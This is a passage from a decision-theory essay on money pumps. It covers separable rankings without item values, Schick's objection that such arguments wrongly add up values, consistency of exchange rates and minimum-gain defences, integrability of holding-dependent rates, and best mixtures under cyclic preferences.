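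The condition that rules this out is separability. Let S, T and X be bundles, where X has no good in common with S or T. Preferences are separable if the agent prefers S to T exactly when it prefers S with X to T with X. The collector's cycle then carries over to pairs:

- A ≻ B gives {A, C} ≻ {B, C}
- B ≻ C gives {A, B} ≻ {A, C}
- C ≻ A gives {B, C} ≻ {A, B}

These are the three swaps in the table. The same holds no matter how many other stamps she owns, as long as they stay in the album throughout.

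Separability also reduces the number of open comparisons, because one preference now determines the answer to several. If we also assume "more is better", three goods leave six open comparisons, which gives 64 possible preference sets. Of these, 12 (about 19%) are rankings, 16 have a cycle of single goods, and the remaining 36 have only mixed cycles like the one above. With four goods, about 0.001% of the possible preference sets are rankings.

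### A pump without a cycle

Suppose an agent passes all these tests. Its preferences over bundles form a ranking, more is always better, and separability holds. We might expect that it values each good separately and ranks bundles by their totals. Bruno de Finetti conjectured as much about probability, where the goods are possible outcomes, the bundles are events, and "preferred" means "more likely". Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved the conjecture in 1959 with a ranking of the 32 bundles of five goods. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, gives four of its comparisons, which in numbers are:

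- {4} ≻ {1, 3}
- {2, 3} ≻ {1, 4}
- {1, 5} ≻ {3, 4}
- {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 5}

No set of values for the individual goods can fit these preferences. If one did, the values on the left would add up to more than the values on the right. But goods 1, 3 and 4 appear twice on each side, and goods 2 and 5 appear once on each side, so the two totals are equal.

Snow can also see what is wrong by comparing the sizes of advantages. The third preference implies that having good 1 matters more than the advantage of {3, 4} over {5}. The fourth implies that this advantage is bigger than the advantage of 2 over 1. The second implies that the advantage of 2 over 1 is bigger than that of 4 over 3, and the first implies that the advantage of 4 over 3 matters more than having good 1. The differences between bundles therefore form a cycle, even though the bundles themselves are perfectly ordered.

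A ranking can contain these four preferences and still be separable. One such ranking starts by valuing goods 1 to 5 at $4, $8, $5, $9 and $10. The two bundles in each of the four comparisons are then worth the same amount, $9, $13, $14 and $18 respectively. The only other ties come from adding the same goods to both sides of one of these four. The ranking orders bundles by total value, breaks the four ties as in the list, and breaks every other tie the same way as the one it came from. It is transitive because no more than two bundles share any value. It is separable because adding the same goods to two bundles changes neither the difference in their value nor the way a tie between them is broken.

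An agent can break the four kinds of tie in 16 ways, and slightly different item values would also produce 14 of them. The other two are the list above and the same list with every preference reversed. *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* (Conder and Slinko, 2004) numbers the goods differently and presents the reversed version as the 1959 example. The pump works on both versions because the dealer can run the trades in either direction.

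### Four albums

Suppose a collector with this ranking keeps four albums, which contain stamps {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {3, 4} and {2, 5}. The dealer has one copy each of stamps 2, 4 and 5. He offers one trade per album, each for a small payment.

| Album | She gives | She gets | Dealer's stamps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1, 3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| second | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 1, 4, 5 |
| third | 3, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 4 |
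| fourth | 2, 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 5 |

If she judges each album separately, she wants all four trades. At the end the dealer has the stamps he started with, so she must have the stamps she started with too, and she has paid him four times.

Unlike in the pump on a cycle, her stamps are now in different albums, and by her own ranking every album has improved. If she cares about the albums one by one, perhaps because each is a present for a different grandchild, her payments bought her something. But she could have moved the stamps between the albums herself for free.

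Unlike a pump that exploits a cycle, this one also runs out of trades. Every paid trade moves an album up a ranking of 32 bundles, so no album can go through more than 31 such trades. The dealer can start again only if she pools her stamps and sorts them back into the old albums.

There is still a hidden cycle here. The ranking covers only bundles with at most one copy of each stamp, while her whole collection has duplicates. Suppose separability also held for collections with duplicates, so that she always preferred a collection with stamp 4 to the same collection with stamps 1 and 3 instead, and likewise for the other three preferences. The four trades would then take her whole collection round a cycle. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) states the general rule for de Finetti's problem: a ranking of this kind fits item values if and only if the preferences, extended in this way, have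 no cycle.

### How many rankings are exposed

The 1959 paper also has a theorem that covers every ranking of this type. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) gives a version in which a ranking fits item values exactly when no list of preferred swaps cancels out. The addition argument above proves one half of this, and the other half comes from geometry. Each preference becomes an arrow with a coordinate for every good, equal to 1 if the agent gains the good, −1 if the agent gives it up, and 0 otherwise. Item values exist if all the arrows point to the same side of some plane through the origin. If no such plane exists, some of the arrows, repeated if necessary, add up to zero, and those arrows are the trades of a pump.

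So a separable ranking is open to a pump of the four-album kind exactly when it has no item values. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that with fewer than five goods, every separable ranking has item values. With five goods, numbered from best to worst, 546 rankings are separable and treat more as better. Of these, 516 have item values, and the other 30 (about 5%) are open to the pump. With six goods, 45,257 of the 169,444 rankings (about 27%) are open to it.

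These are shares of the agents that avoid every ordinary cycle. When separable preferences are drawn by coin flips, hardly any agents avoid them all, so the four-album pump adds almost nothing to the total number of exposed agents. It matters because it exposes agents that would pass the usual test.

Finding the trades can be hard. Conder and Slinko report that no two or three preferences of a separable ranking can cancel, and that with five goods four are always enough if any cancel. The economist Peter Fishburn conjectured that n − 1 different preferences would always be enough for n goods. Conder and Slinko refute this for seven goods. They give the goods values of 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11, which leave exactly seven kinds of tie, and break the ties so that the seven resulting preferences cancel only when all are used. An agent with that ranking could check every group of six preferences,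 find none that cancels, and still lose money in seven trades.

### Is a package worth the sum of its parts?

Frederic Schick's 1986 paper, cited earlier on foresight, also objects to how money pump arguments add up values. It makes the same objection to arguments that use Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Both kinds of argument add up what the agent would pay for each item alone and treat the sum as what it would pay for all of them. People don't generally value things that way. Someone caught in the rain might pay $10 for either of two umbrellas but would not pay $20 for both. Similarly, an agent can find each trade in a series worth its price on its own, but refuse the whole series because it sees that together the trades would only lose it money.

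Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, finds the same objection in a 1978 paper by Henry Kyburg and considers it an important criticism that remains after many of the standard ones have been answered. Armendt answers the standard ones by drawing on the philosopher Brian Skyrms and a remark of Ramsey's. On this view, the agent's fault is that it values the same thing in two ways, depending on how someone describes it. The sure loss is only a vivid illustration of this fault, in which a trader sells the thing to the agent at the higher value and buys it back at the lower.

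This works only if the thing sold and the thing bought back are the same, or equivalent in every way that matters to the agent. As Armendt says, valuing different things differently is not irrational. The condition clearly holds for the collector with two stamps out of three, because she ends with the same pair in the same album. The case of the four albums is less clear. If she cares how the stamps are sorted, the old and new albums are different things to her. If she cares only about the collection as a whole, she has no reason to let her ranking of single albums decide her trades, and her preferences over whole collections may be coherent.

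The package assumption is easier to defend for bets. Suppose the five goods are possible outcomes, one of which will happen, and each album is a bet that pays $1 if the outcome is one of those listed. The four bets she gives up and the four she gets pay the same total whatever happens. If outcome 3 occurs, each set pays $2. The value of dollars adds up in a way that the value of stamps need not, at least when the sums are too small to change what another dollar is worth to her. Snow uses bets of this kind to argue that she is mistaken to think one set better than the other, even if nobody charges her for the exchange. *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability* (2022) proves a general result for judgements of which event is more likely. A person's preferred acts leave her systematically open to doing worse than she could have done for certain if and only if no probability measure,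 or set of them, fits her judgements.

In another reply, *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, Rabinowicz (2006) agrees with Schick that an agent competent in logic and mathematics loses money only if it decides matters one by one instead of all together. But deciding everything together is often laborious or inconvenient, especially when the opportunities come at different times. With only 20 goods there are over a million bundles and about 550 billion pairs of them. Rabinowicz therefore takes the arguments to show that if an agent wants to be able to decide things separately, it should have preferences that won't lose it money when it does. That seems right for the four albums. The collector has a practical reason to use item values, but the arguments don't show that she is irrational if she does not.

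### Which pumps need the assumption

The pump on Mr S. involves no package of goods, because he holds only one post at a time. Schick's objection still applies to his series of trades, but only as a point about whether he foresees the later offers. It does not apply to the upfront pump, in which he pays at the first offer to keep his post. Whatever he does there, he ends with one post and at most one payment, so there is nothing to add up, and he knows all the offers when he pays.

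If we know only how the collector with two of the three stamps ranks single stamps, the pump against her has to assume separability. If we know directly that her preferences over pairs form a cycle, the pump needs no assumption about how her ranking of single stamps determines her ranking of pairs. She could still refuse the series of trades, but she has to do it early. After one trade she has a pair she prefers to her original pair. After two she has A and C, which she likes less than the A and B she began with, and she is $2 poorer. If she notices the pattern only at the dealer's third offer, refusing it won't get her back to where she started.

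Jones is a harder case for Schick. Her three offers are independent, so she can choose among eight packages of acceptances and refusals. Accepting all three is clearly worse than refusing all three, since it gets her the same ice cream for more money. But she prefers accepting only the first to refusing all three, accepting the first two to accepting only the first, and accepting all three to accepting the first two. Her preferences over packages therefore contain a cycle, and whichever package she considers, she prefers another. She can refuse all three offers and keep her money, but her preferences give her no more reason to choose that package than any other.

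The collector with four albums has no such trouble. She can rank whole collections by the values of their items, for example, and use her peculiar ranking only when an album is all she has. When the dealer makes his four offers, she sees that she would end with the collection she already has, so she refuses to pay. Her preferences give her no other reason to trade. Of the pumps so far, hers is the only one that depends entirely on adding up separate judgements, and Schick's objection defeats it unless she has some reason to judge the albums one at a time.

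## A trader in divisible goods

An agent can trade grain, petrol or money in any quantity, unlike stamps or job contracts. To trade divisible goods, it needs more than a ranking, because it has to decide how much of one good to accept for another. In the simplest case, it has an exchange rate for every pair of goods, which is the quantity of one that it would be indifferent to swapping for one unit of the other. This rate doesn't depend on how much of either good it holds.

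Let the goods be kilos of almonds (A), beans (B) and corn (C), with these rates:

- 1 A = 2 B
- 1 B = 2 C
- 1 A = 3 C

Kilo for kilo, the agent prefers almonds to beans, beans to corn and almonds to corn, so this ranking contains no cycle. The agent values a kilo of almonds at 3 kilos of corn when it compares the two directly, but its exchange rates through beans imply a value of 4. An exploiter can therefore trade the agent 3 kilos of corn for a kilo of almonds, the almonds for beans, and the beans for 4 kilos of corn.

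| Trade | Exploiter gives | Exploiter gets |
|---|---|---|
| corn for almonds | 3 C | 1 A |
| almonds for beans | 1 A | 2 B |
| beans for corn | 2 B | 4 C |

The agent is indifferent to each of these trades, so the exploiter has to offer better terms. He can pay 3.1 kilos of corn for the almonds, ask only 1.95 kilos of beans when he trades them back, and ask only 3.8 kilos of corn for those beans, which the agent values at 3.9. The agent now prefers making each trade to refusing it, and the exploiter still gains 0.7 kilos of corn.

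The pump works even if the agent starts with only corn. If it has 4 kilos, the exploiter can offer it 2 kilos of beans for the corn, 1 kilo of almonds for the beans, and 3 kilos of corn for the almonds. Unlike Mr S., who lost a fixed sum per lap, the agent loses a fixed share of its remaining corn, up to a quarter, so ten laps could leave it with less than 6% of what it started with.

The agent's ranking of single kilos depends partly on the units. If beans came in three-kilo sacks, a sack would be worth one and a half kilos of almonds and would rank first. Some quantities even produce a cycle, such as parcels of 1 kilo of almonds, 1.8 kilos of beans and 3.3 kilos of corn. The agent prefers the almonds to the beans, because it would take 2 kilos of beans to match them. It prefers the beans to the corn, because 1.8 kilos of beans are worth 3.6 kilos of corn. And it prefers the corn to the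 almonds, because 3 kilos of corn would be enough to match them. The exploiter can treat the parcels like Mr S.'s three posts, and can use the upfront pump if the agent looks ahead.

### One value per good

Write r(A,B) for the number of units of B that the agent considers equal to one unit of A. A three-step loop gives the exploiter nothing in either direction only if

r(A,B) × r(B,C) = r(A,C).

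In the example the left side is 4 and the right side is 3. If the equation holds for every three goods, the agent has a single value for each good. To find the values, we can choose any good, say corn, and let v(A) be the rate of A in corn. Then r(A,B) = r(A,C) × r(C,B) = v(A)/v(B), and the same goes for every other pair. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

log r(A,B) = log v(A) − log v(B).

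Conversely, if a trader's exchange rates are ratios of the values they assign to the goods, no loop of trades at those rates, however long, can leave them with less than they started with. The rates round the loop multiply to 1, because each value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, state this result for an economy in which people barter goods at fixed rates. They call the values a universal equivalent, which they describe as an abstraction of money. Their result requires a rate for every pair of goods. If some pairs have no rate, the rates can pass the test on every triple that has all three rates and still fail on a longer loop. In their example, the only failing loops go through six goods.

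Cournot (1838) derived the condition much earlier, in *Researches into the mathematical principles*, for exchange rates between banking centres. He pictured the centres as points on a straight line, with the logarithm of each rate as the distance between two of them. If a direct rate were worse than the rate through a third centre, people would send their money through the third centre, and he expected this trade to keep restoring the condition. Our agent's rates, by contrast, stay the same however often the exploiter trades with the agent.

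Cournot also counted the rates among n goods, which number n(n−1)/2, one for each pair. The agent can produce them all from n values, one for each good, but doubling every value changes no rate, so only n − 1 of the values are free. Consistency therefore imposes n(n−1)/2 − (n−1) = (n−1)(n−2)/2 conditions on the rates.

| Goods | Rates | Free values | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
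| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 4,851 |

For three goods, we can plot an agent as a point in space whose coordinates are the logarithms of its three rates. The consistent agents all lie on one plane. So with three or more goods, almost all agents with fixed exchange rates are exposed to a money pump, in the sense that the exceptions have zero volume. But if coin flips decide the preferences between three atomic goods, three agents in four have no cycle. Cournot made a similar observation about the costs of shipping silver between three centres. He thought it "infinitely improbable" that the three costs would satisfy the equation exactly, because separate causes determine each one.

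An agent is more likely to be consistent if its exchange rates are round numbers. Suppose it draws each rate, with equal chances, from ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4. With three goods, 19 of the 125 possible sets of rates are consistent, or about 15%. With ten goods, the share falls to about 2 in 10²⁷.

To check ten goods for consistency, it is enough to check the 36 triples, out of 120, that include one chosen good, such as corn. If all 36 are consistent, the agent has a value in corn for every good, and the other 84 triples are consistent too. So if the rates are inconsistent anywhere, they are inconsistent on some triple that includes corn, and an exploiter who insists on starting and finishing with corn can still find a profitable loop of three trades.

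### The linear part and the cyclic part

In any table of exchange rates, the logarithm of each rate is the sum of a part that comes from the goods' values and a part that consists only of loops. Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, call these the linear and cyclic parts, and credit the decomposition to Jiang and colleagues and to Donald Saari. The two parts are orthogonal, so the linear part gives the consistent table closest to the agent's, measured by the sum of squared differences between logarithms.

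The linear part is easy to compute when every pair has a rate. *Application of log-Chebyshev approximation and tropical algebra to multicriteria problems* (Krivulin, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the value of each good is the geometric mean of its rates against all the goods, including itself. For almonds this is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 3. If we scale the results so that corn is worth 1, beans are worth 1.82 and almonds 3.30. By these values, the parcels of 1, 1.8 and 3.3 kilos that formed a cycle are almost equal. The cyclic part is the remaining error, in which the agent overrates almonds against beans, beans against corn, and corn against almonds by about 10% each.

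A ranking can be transitive even though the cyclic part isn't zero. Singh and Davidov give an example that works for any three goods. In the linear part, A beats B by a, B beats C by a, and A beats C by 2a. The cyclic part adds b to A over B, to B over C, and to C over A. The combined strengths are then

- A over B: a + b
- B over C: a + b
- A over C: 2a − b

The agent ranks the goods in the order A, B, C as long as b is less than 2a. If b is larger, the preference for A over C reverses and completes a cycle. But the exploiter's gain on each lap depends on the sum around the loop, (a + b) + (a + b) − (2a − b) = 3b, which does not depend on a. A large linear part therefore hides the cyclic part in the ranking but does not protect the agent from the pump.

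The same thing can happen with atomic goods if the agent's margins are known. Suppose an agent ranks A, B and C in that order and would pay up to $1 for any improvement, from C to B, from B to A, or straight from C to A, and that $1 would compensate it for going back from A to C. The exploiter can sell it the two single steps for nearly $2, then buy back the double step for slightly more than $1. The agent ends where it started, almost a dollar poorer, without ever departing from its ranking. Mr S.'s values for steps in rank failed to add up in the same way, by enough to create a cycle.

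The cyclic part has (n−1)(n−2)/2 dimensions, one for each condition a consistent agent must meet, and the linear part has n − 1. If the logarithms of the rates are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the linear part accounts on average for 2/n of the total sum of squares. That is two thirds for three goods, 20% for ten and 2% for a hundred. Such an agent is as artificial as the one that tossed coins, and somebody with a rough idea of what things are worth would have a much larger linear part. A smaller cyclic part lowers the exploiter's profit per lap, but the profit disappears only if every loop cancels exactly.

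### Demanding a minimum gain

An agent can keep its rates and still protect itself by refusing any trade that doesn't leave it clearly better off. Suppose it accepts a trade only if, by its own rate, what it gets is worth at least g times what it gives. With g = 1.1, it demands a gain of at least 10%.

If the agent has 4 kilos of corn, the exploiter must now give it 2.2 kilos of beans for the corn, then 1.21 kilos of almonds for the beans, then 3.993 kilos of corn for the almonds. The agent loses 7 grams. With a minimum gain of 10.1%, it would finish with slightly more than 4 kilos, so the exploiter would stop. In general, if the rates around a loop of k trades multiply to L, the exploiter makes no profit once gᵏ is at least L. The agent therefore needs a minimum gain of at least L^(1/k), which is 1.1006 for L = 4/3 and three trades.

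The minimum has to be a percentage. If the agent asked for a flat kilo of corn on every trade, the exploiter could run the loop on 400 kilos, and the agent would get back only a few kilos more than 300.

An agent that demands a minimum gain on each trade can make every loop of three trades unprofitable for an exploiter and still be exploited through a longer loop. Suppose an agent overrates parcel A against B, B against C, C against D and D against A by 10% each, but has the right rate between A and C and between B and D. A loop of three trades uses two of these mistakes, which multiply to 1.21, so a minimum gain of 7% makes it unprofitable. The loop through all four parcels uses all four mistakes, which multiply to about 1.46. With a minimum gain of 7%, an exploiter can still make almost 12% on this loop, and the agent would have to demand 10% to stop him. If an agent demands no minimum,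 we only need to check loops of three.

Krivulin's paper is about a different problem that has the same answer. People often have to derive a single score for each option from inconsistent judgements of how many times better one option is than another. Krivulin finds the scores that minimize the largest error, measured as a ratio. If one value per good fits all the agent's rates to within a factor of g, then the agent is safe if it requires a minimum gain of g. It may overrate what it gets by a factor of up to g, but it also demands g times as much, so it never gives up more than it gets by the fitted values.

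The converse is also true. Suppose a minimum gain of g prevents an exploiter from profiting from any loop of trades. Let the value of each good be the most corn that the exploiter could get from the agent for one unit, through any series of trades. This amount is finite because he can't profit from loops. It is also at least what he would get by trading for some other good first, so the values fit every rate to within g. The smallest possible error in Krivulin's problem is therefore the smallest minimum gain that protects the agent from exploitation.

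With a minimum gain, the set of safe agents no longer has zero volume. An agent with three goods can be safe anywhere in a slab on both sides of the plane where consistent agents lie. The share of agents inside the slab depends on how accurate their rates are. The table below is based on an agent that has a true value for each of three goods, but whose three rates each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 5%. The agent's loss from refusing trades with smaller gains is calculated for offers that vary around its own rate with a standard deviation of 10%. Both the errors and the offers are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

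| Minimum gain | Agents that are safe | Good offers refused | Total gain missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 27% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 51% | 16% | 2% |
| 5% | 91% | 37% | 11% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 66% | 37% |

With a moderate minimum, the agent refuses the offers with the least to gain, so it loses less than one would expect from the number of refusals. The minimum works less well with more goods. With ten goods and the same errors, a minimum gain of 5% leaves about 11 of the 120 triples open on average. The agent can also miss a series of small improvements. If each of ten successive trades would make it 4% better off, an agent with a 5% minimum refuses them all, although together they would have made it 48% better off.

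A minimum gain gives the agent two rates for each pair of goods, one for buying and one for selling, like the bid and ask rates in a currency market. *Graph-based Semi-Supervised & Active Learning for Edge Flows* (2019) starts from such market rates and finds fair rates by penalising the cyclic part. An agent could do the same with its own rates and adopt the fitted values, and then it would not need to refuse good trades. It would still have to choose a fitting method. Krivulin notes that existing methods can give contradictory results from the same comparisons, and his own method can leave several sets of values that fit equally well. The minimum gain suits an agent that knows its rates are rough but can't review them all.

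### Rates that depend on what the agent holds

An agent with fixed exchange rates would trade away its last kilo of beans on the same terms as its hundredth, which few people would do. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) describes a more realistic consumer, whose subjective value for each good changes with its holdings. The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of their values at the current holding. At any one moment this consumer has a single value for each good, so it passes every test in the first half of this section. Its exchange rates can be inconsistent only across different holdings.

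Suppose an agent buys and sells jam (x) and bread (y) for money. It will pay 1 + y for a unit of jam when it holds y units of bread, because jam is more useful to it with bread. It will pay 1 for a unit of bread, whatever else it holds, and it sells both goods at the same prices. An exploiter then makes four trades with it.

| Trade | Jam and bread held before | Price by the agent's own rate | Money, compared with the start |
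|---|---|---|---|
| buys bread | 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |
| buys jam | 0, 1 | 2 | −3 |
| sells bread | 1, 1 | 1 | −2 |
| sells jam | 1, 0 | 1 | −1 |

Every price is fair by the agent's own rates at the time, yet the agent ends with no jam, no bread and one unit less money. The exploiter could improve each price by 0.1 in the agent's favour, making the agent strictly better off at every step, and still keep 0.6.

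The agent loses money because it buys jam while holding bread, which raises the price it pays, and sells the jam after the bread is gone. In the opposite order, it would buy jam for 1, buy bread for 1, sell the jam for 2 and sell the bread for 1, gaining 1. The order matters because each unit of bread raises the agent's price for jam by 1, while jam doesn't affect its price for bread. If the agent also paid 1 + x for bread when it held x units of jam, it would get 2 for the bread in the third trade of the original order and break even. A holding of x units of jam and y units of bread would then be worth x + y + xy, and the agent would always pay or receive the difference in worth between one holding and the next.

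This is the condition of symmetric cross-effects. A little more bread must change the price of jam by as much as a little more jam changes the price of bread. If the two effects differ by c, an agent that buys and sells h units of each good in a loop loses c × h². This loss is very small for small loops, so a minimum gain can stop them. Suppose the agent with c = 1 demands an extra d in money on each unit it trades. The four trades then bring it 4 × h × d, which covers the loss as long as h is no more than 4d. A minimum gain of 0.25 per unit stops the loop in the table, but the same agent would still lose money on a loop with two units of each good. One minimum gain protects the agent at every scale when rates are fixed, but when rates depend on holdings, the agent also has to limit how much it trades.

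### Why it takes three goods

The loop with jam and bread involves a third good, money. If the agent could only barter jam for bread, it would be safe from the money pump. It would still value a unit of jam at 1 + y units of bread, but the utility function x + ln(1 + y) gives that same rate, and a series of trades that each raise utility can't return the agent to the goods it started with.

The same is true for any smooth rates between two goods. We can plot the agent's holdings on a graph, with jam on one axis and bread on the other. The agent's rate at each point gives the direction of a fair trade, and following these directions traces out an indifference curve. The curves fill the graph and never cross, like contour lines. Every trade the agent prefers takes it to a higher curve, so it can't return to its starting point without making a trade that takes it to a lower one.

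With three goods (jam, bread and money), the small fair trades from each holding lie on a flat tile rather than along a line. If the tiles join up into smooth surfaces, the surfaces act as contours and the agent is safe from money pumps. But the tiles may not fit together. The agent can then make a series of small fair trades, each along the tile at its current holding, and end with the same jam and bread but a different amount of money.

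The tiles fit only if the rates meet a condition called integrability. For goods i, j and k, with quantities x and subjective values g, it is

gᵢ(∂gⱼ/∂xₖ − ∂gₖ/∂xⱼ) + gⱼ(∂gₖ/∂xᵢ − ∂gᵢ/∂xₖ) + gₖ(∂gᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂gⱼ/∂xᵢ) = 0.

Here ∂gᵢ/∂xⱼ is the rate at which the value of good i changes as the agent gets more of good j. The values of jam, bread and money are 1 + y, 1 and 1. The only nonzero rate is the effect of bread on the value of jam, so the left side equals 1 and the condition fails at every holding.

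The formula is easier to read if money is one of the goods and the other values are expressed as prices in money. When the agent buys a little more bread at the fair price, the price of jam must change by as much as the price of bread would if the agent bought a little more jam instead. These changes include the effect of having less money, which matters if, for example, a poorer agent would pay less for jam. Hosoya arranges the effects in a table called the Antonelli matrix, with a row and a column for every good except money, and shows that integrability holds when the table is symmetric. For n goods, symmetry takes (n−1)(n−2)/2 equations. An agent with fixed rates had to satisfy the same number of equations once, but here the agent has to satisfy them at practically every holding.

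With two goods the table has a single entry, so it is always symmetric. With three or more, the symmetric tables have volume zero among all tables of the same size. Volume isn't well defined for whole systems of smooth rates, which would need infinitely many coordinates, so Hosoya instead proves that the systems satisfying the condition are nowhere dense. Every region in the space of possible rates contains a smaller region with no safe agent. Hosoya concludes that economists make a strong assumption whenever they model a person as maximising utility.

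The result doesn't show how much an exposed agent could lose. If the two cross-effects for jam and bread differed by 0.01 instead of 1, the four trades would cost the agent a hundredth of a unit of money, and it could protect itself by requiring a trivial minimum gain from each trade. People who reason roughly from what a holding is worth to them could easily be this close to consistency, yet nearly all of them would count as exposed.

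### From Volterra's review to Ville's cycles

Economists encountered this condition in the nineteenth century, when they wanted to derive utility from observable choices. Suda (2007), in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*, credits Giovanni Antonelli with first stating the problem and the condition, in 1886. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto took up the problem in 1892. He required symmetric cross-effects even for two goods, which later historians called a mistake.

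Suda defends Pareto, who at that time thought of the marginal utility of a good, the extra satisfaction from a little more of it, as a quantity with a definite size. To get total utility, he had to add up these amounts along some path of increasing holdings. The total is the same along every path only if the cross-effects are symmetric. If only the ratio between the marginal utilities matters, two goods need no such condition, as Pareto correctly said in a later part of the same series. For example, the agent's prices for jam and bread add up to different totals along different paths, but the ratio of the prices fits a utility function.

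In 1906 Pareto published a textbook, the *Manuale di economia politica*, which started from indifference curves instead. The mathematician Vito Volterra reviewed it the same year in *L'economia matematica ed il nuovo manuale del prof. Pareto* (Volterra 1906), and pointed out that the step from two goods to three needed more care than the book gave it. With two goods, there is always a multiplier that turns the rates into the slopes of a single utility function, but with three or more there may be none. The criticism was milder than its later fame suggests. Volterra noted that Pareto had examined the question in an earlier article, by an equivalent method that reminded him of arguments about closed cycles in the physics of energy, and he regretted only that the book left it out. He added that the problem doesn't arise in the case Pareto stressed most, where the value of each good depends only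 on its own quantity and all the cross-effects are therefore zero.

Pareto responded by linking the condition to the order in which a person consumes things. The pleasure of a meal, for example, may well depend on whether the soup or the pudding comes first. But this explains only part of the problem, because the agent in the pump doesn't consume anything. It holds bread and jam for a while and then sells them, so unless it cares about the order in which it owned them, it has lost money and gained nothing in return.

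In 1946 the mathematician Jean Ville put the problem in a form close to a money pump. He considered an agent whose holdings change continuously and end up where they started, though every moment of the change is an improvement by the agent's own values. Hosoya calls such a path a Ville curve, and rates satisfy Ville's axiom if there is none. Leonid Hurwicz and Marcel Richter proved in 1979 that for smooth rates the axiom is equivalent to integrability, and Hosoya extends the result to some rates with kinks.

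Paul Samuelson described the loss more directly in 1950. His consumer is indifferent between a first bundle and a second, between the second and a third, and between the third and a scaled-down copy of the first. Someone who offered these exchanges in turn could keep the difference, and Samuelson called such a consumer "easily cheated". He assumed that the consumer has an indifference curve between any two bundles. This is justified because trading only mixtures of two bundles amounts to trading two goods, and indifference curves always exist for two goods, so the problem arises only when three of these curves meet.

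Hosoya proves that Samuelson's three exchanges are available whenever the rates violate Ville's axiom. Each exchange uses mixtures of only two bundles, and the agent improves at every moment but ends with a scaled-down copy of its first bundle. The same method gives a preference between any two bundles. We start from one and follow fair trades through mixtures of the two until we reach a multiple of the other. The preference depends on whether that multiple is larger or smaller than 1. Hosoya shows that these preferences are transitive exactly when Ville's axiom holds, which connects the changing rates to the cycles of earlier sections.

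An agent that violates Ville's axiom can cycle even when no one exploits it. Hosoya also considers a consumer that has a fixed budget, knows its values only at its current holding, and keeps moving in some direction it counts as an improvement. If its rates violate the axiom, it never settles for some budget and some way of improving.

It is hard to tell from purchases how many real consumers satisfy the condition. A symmetric Antonelli matrix corresponds to Slutsky symmetry in demand, which means that, after income is adjusted to make up for the price change, a small rise in the price of one good changes purchases of a second by the same amount as an equal rise in the price of the second changes purchases of the first. *Untestability of Average Slutsky Symmetry* (2025) proves that data on different people's purchases at one time can never refute this symmetry for the average consumer, because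 some symmetric table of average responses always fits them. A method that doesn't use averages might still be able to test individuals. The average could also become testable if researchers assumed limits on how strongly demand responds to income.

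## An agent offered shares or lotteries

An agent can also mix goods in various proportions. A mixture may consist of physical shares, such as a year divided between three towns, or of chances, such as a ticket to one of three towns chosen by the roll of a die. Even if an agent's preferences over single goods form a cycle, there may be a mixture that it wouldn't swap for anything else.

Suppose a retired teacher can live in town A, B or C. She prefers a year in A to a year in B, a year in B to a year in C, and a year in C to a year in A. A letting agent who offers her one town at a time can charge her for every move. But she might do better to spend part of the year in each town.

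### Comparing mixtures

To compare mixtures, we need to know how strongly the teacher prefers one town to another. In 1982 Peter Fishburn proposed a model that gives each pair of goods a number for this strength. The strength of B over A is the negative of the strength of A over B, so economists call the model skew-symmetric. Suppose the strength of her preference is 1 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 3 for C over A.

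The strength of her preference for one mixture over another is the average over all pairs of goods, one from each mixture. If the first mixture contains a share pᵢ of good i, the second contains a share qⱼ of good j, and s(i,j) is the strength of i over j, then

S(p,q) = the sum, over all i and j, of pᵢ × qⱼ × s(i,j).

She prefers the first mixture if S is positive and is indifferent if S is zero. For example, half a year in A and half in B scores ½ × (−3) + ½ × 2 = −½ against a year in C, so she prefers C.

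Expected utility is the special case where each strength is a difference between two utilities. The teacher's strengths would then have to add up to zero around her cycle, but they add up to 6.

Her best mixture is 1/3 A, 1/2 B and 1/6 C, or four months, six months and two months.

| Compared with a full year in | Her time in A adds | Her time in B adds | Her time in C adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
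| A | 0 | ½ × (−1) | 1/6 × 3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 × 1 | 0 | 1/6 × (−2) | 0 |
| C | 1/3 × (−3) | ½ × 2 | 0 | 0 |

Against any other mixture, the score is an average of these three zeros, so it is also zero. She has no preference between this mixture and any alternative. In any cycle of three goods, each good's share is proportional to the strength of her preference between the other two. B gets the largest share because her strongest preference is between C and A.

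### Why there is always a best mixture

Fishburn credited Kreweras with first showing, in 1961, that an agent with cyclic preferences can have a best mixture. In *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) explain that in the skew-symmetric model this follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

In a two-player game, each player chooses a mixture, and the second pays the first an amount equal to the strength of the teacher's preference for the first player's mixture over the second's. If the strength is negative, the first player pays instead. By the minimax theorem, the game has a value v, which means the first player has a mixture that wins at least v whatever the second chooses, and the second has a mixture that loses at most v whatever the first chooses.

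If v were positive, the first player's mixture would score above zero against itself, but every mixture scores zero against itself. If v were negative, the first player would lose even by choosing the same mixture as the second player, which is impossible for the same reason. So v is zero, and some mixture scores at least zero against every other. This holds for any finite number of goods and any strengths.

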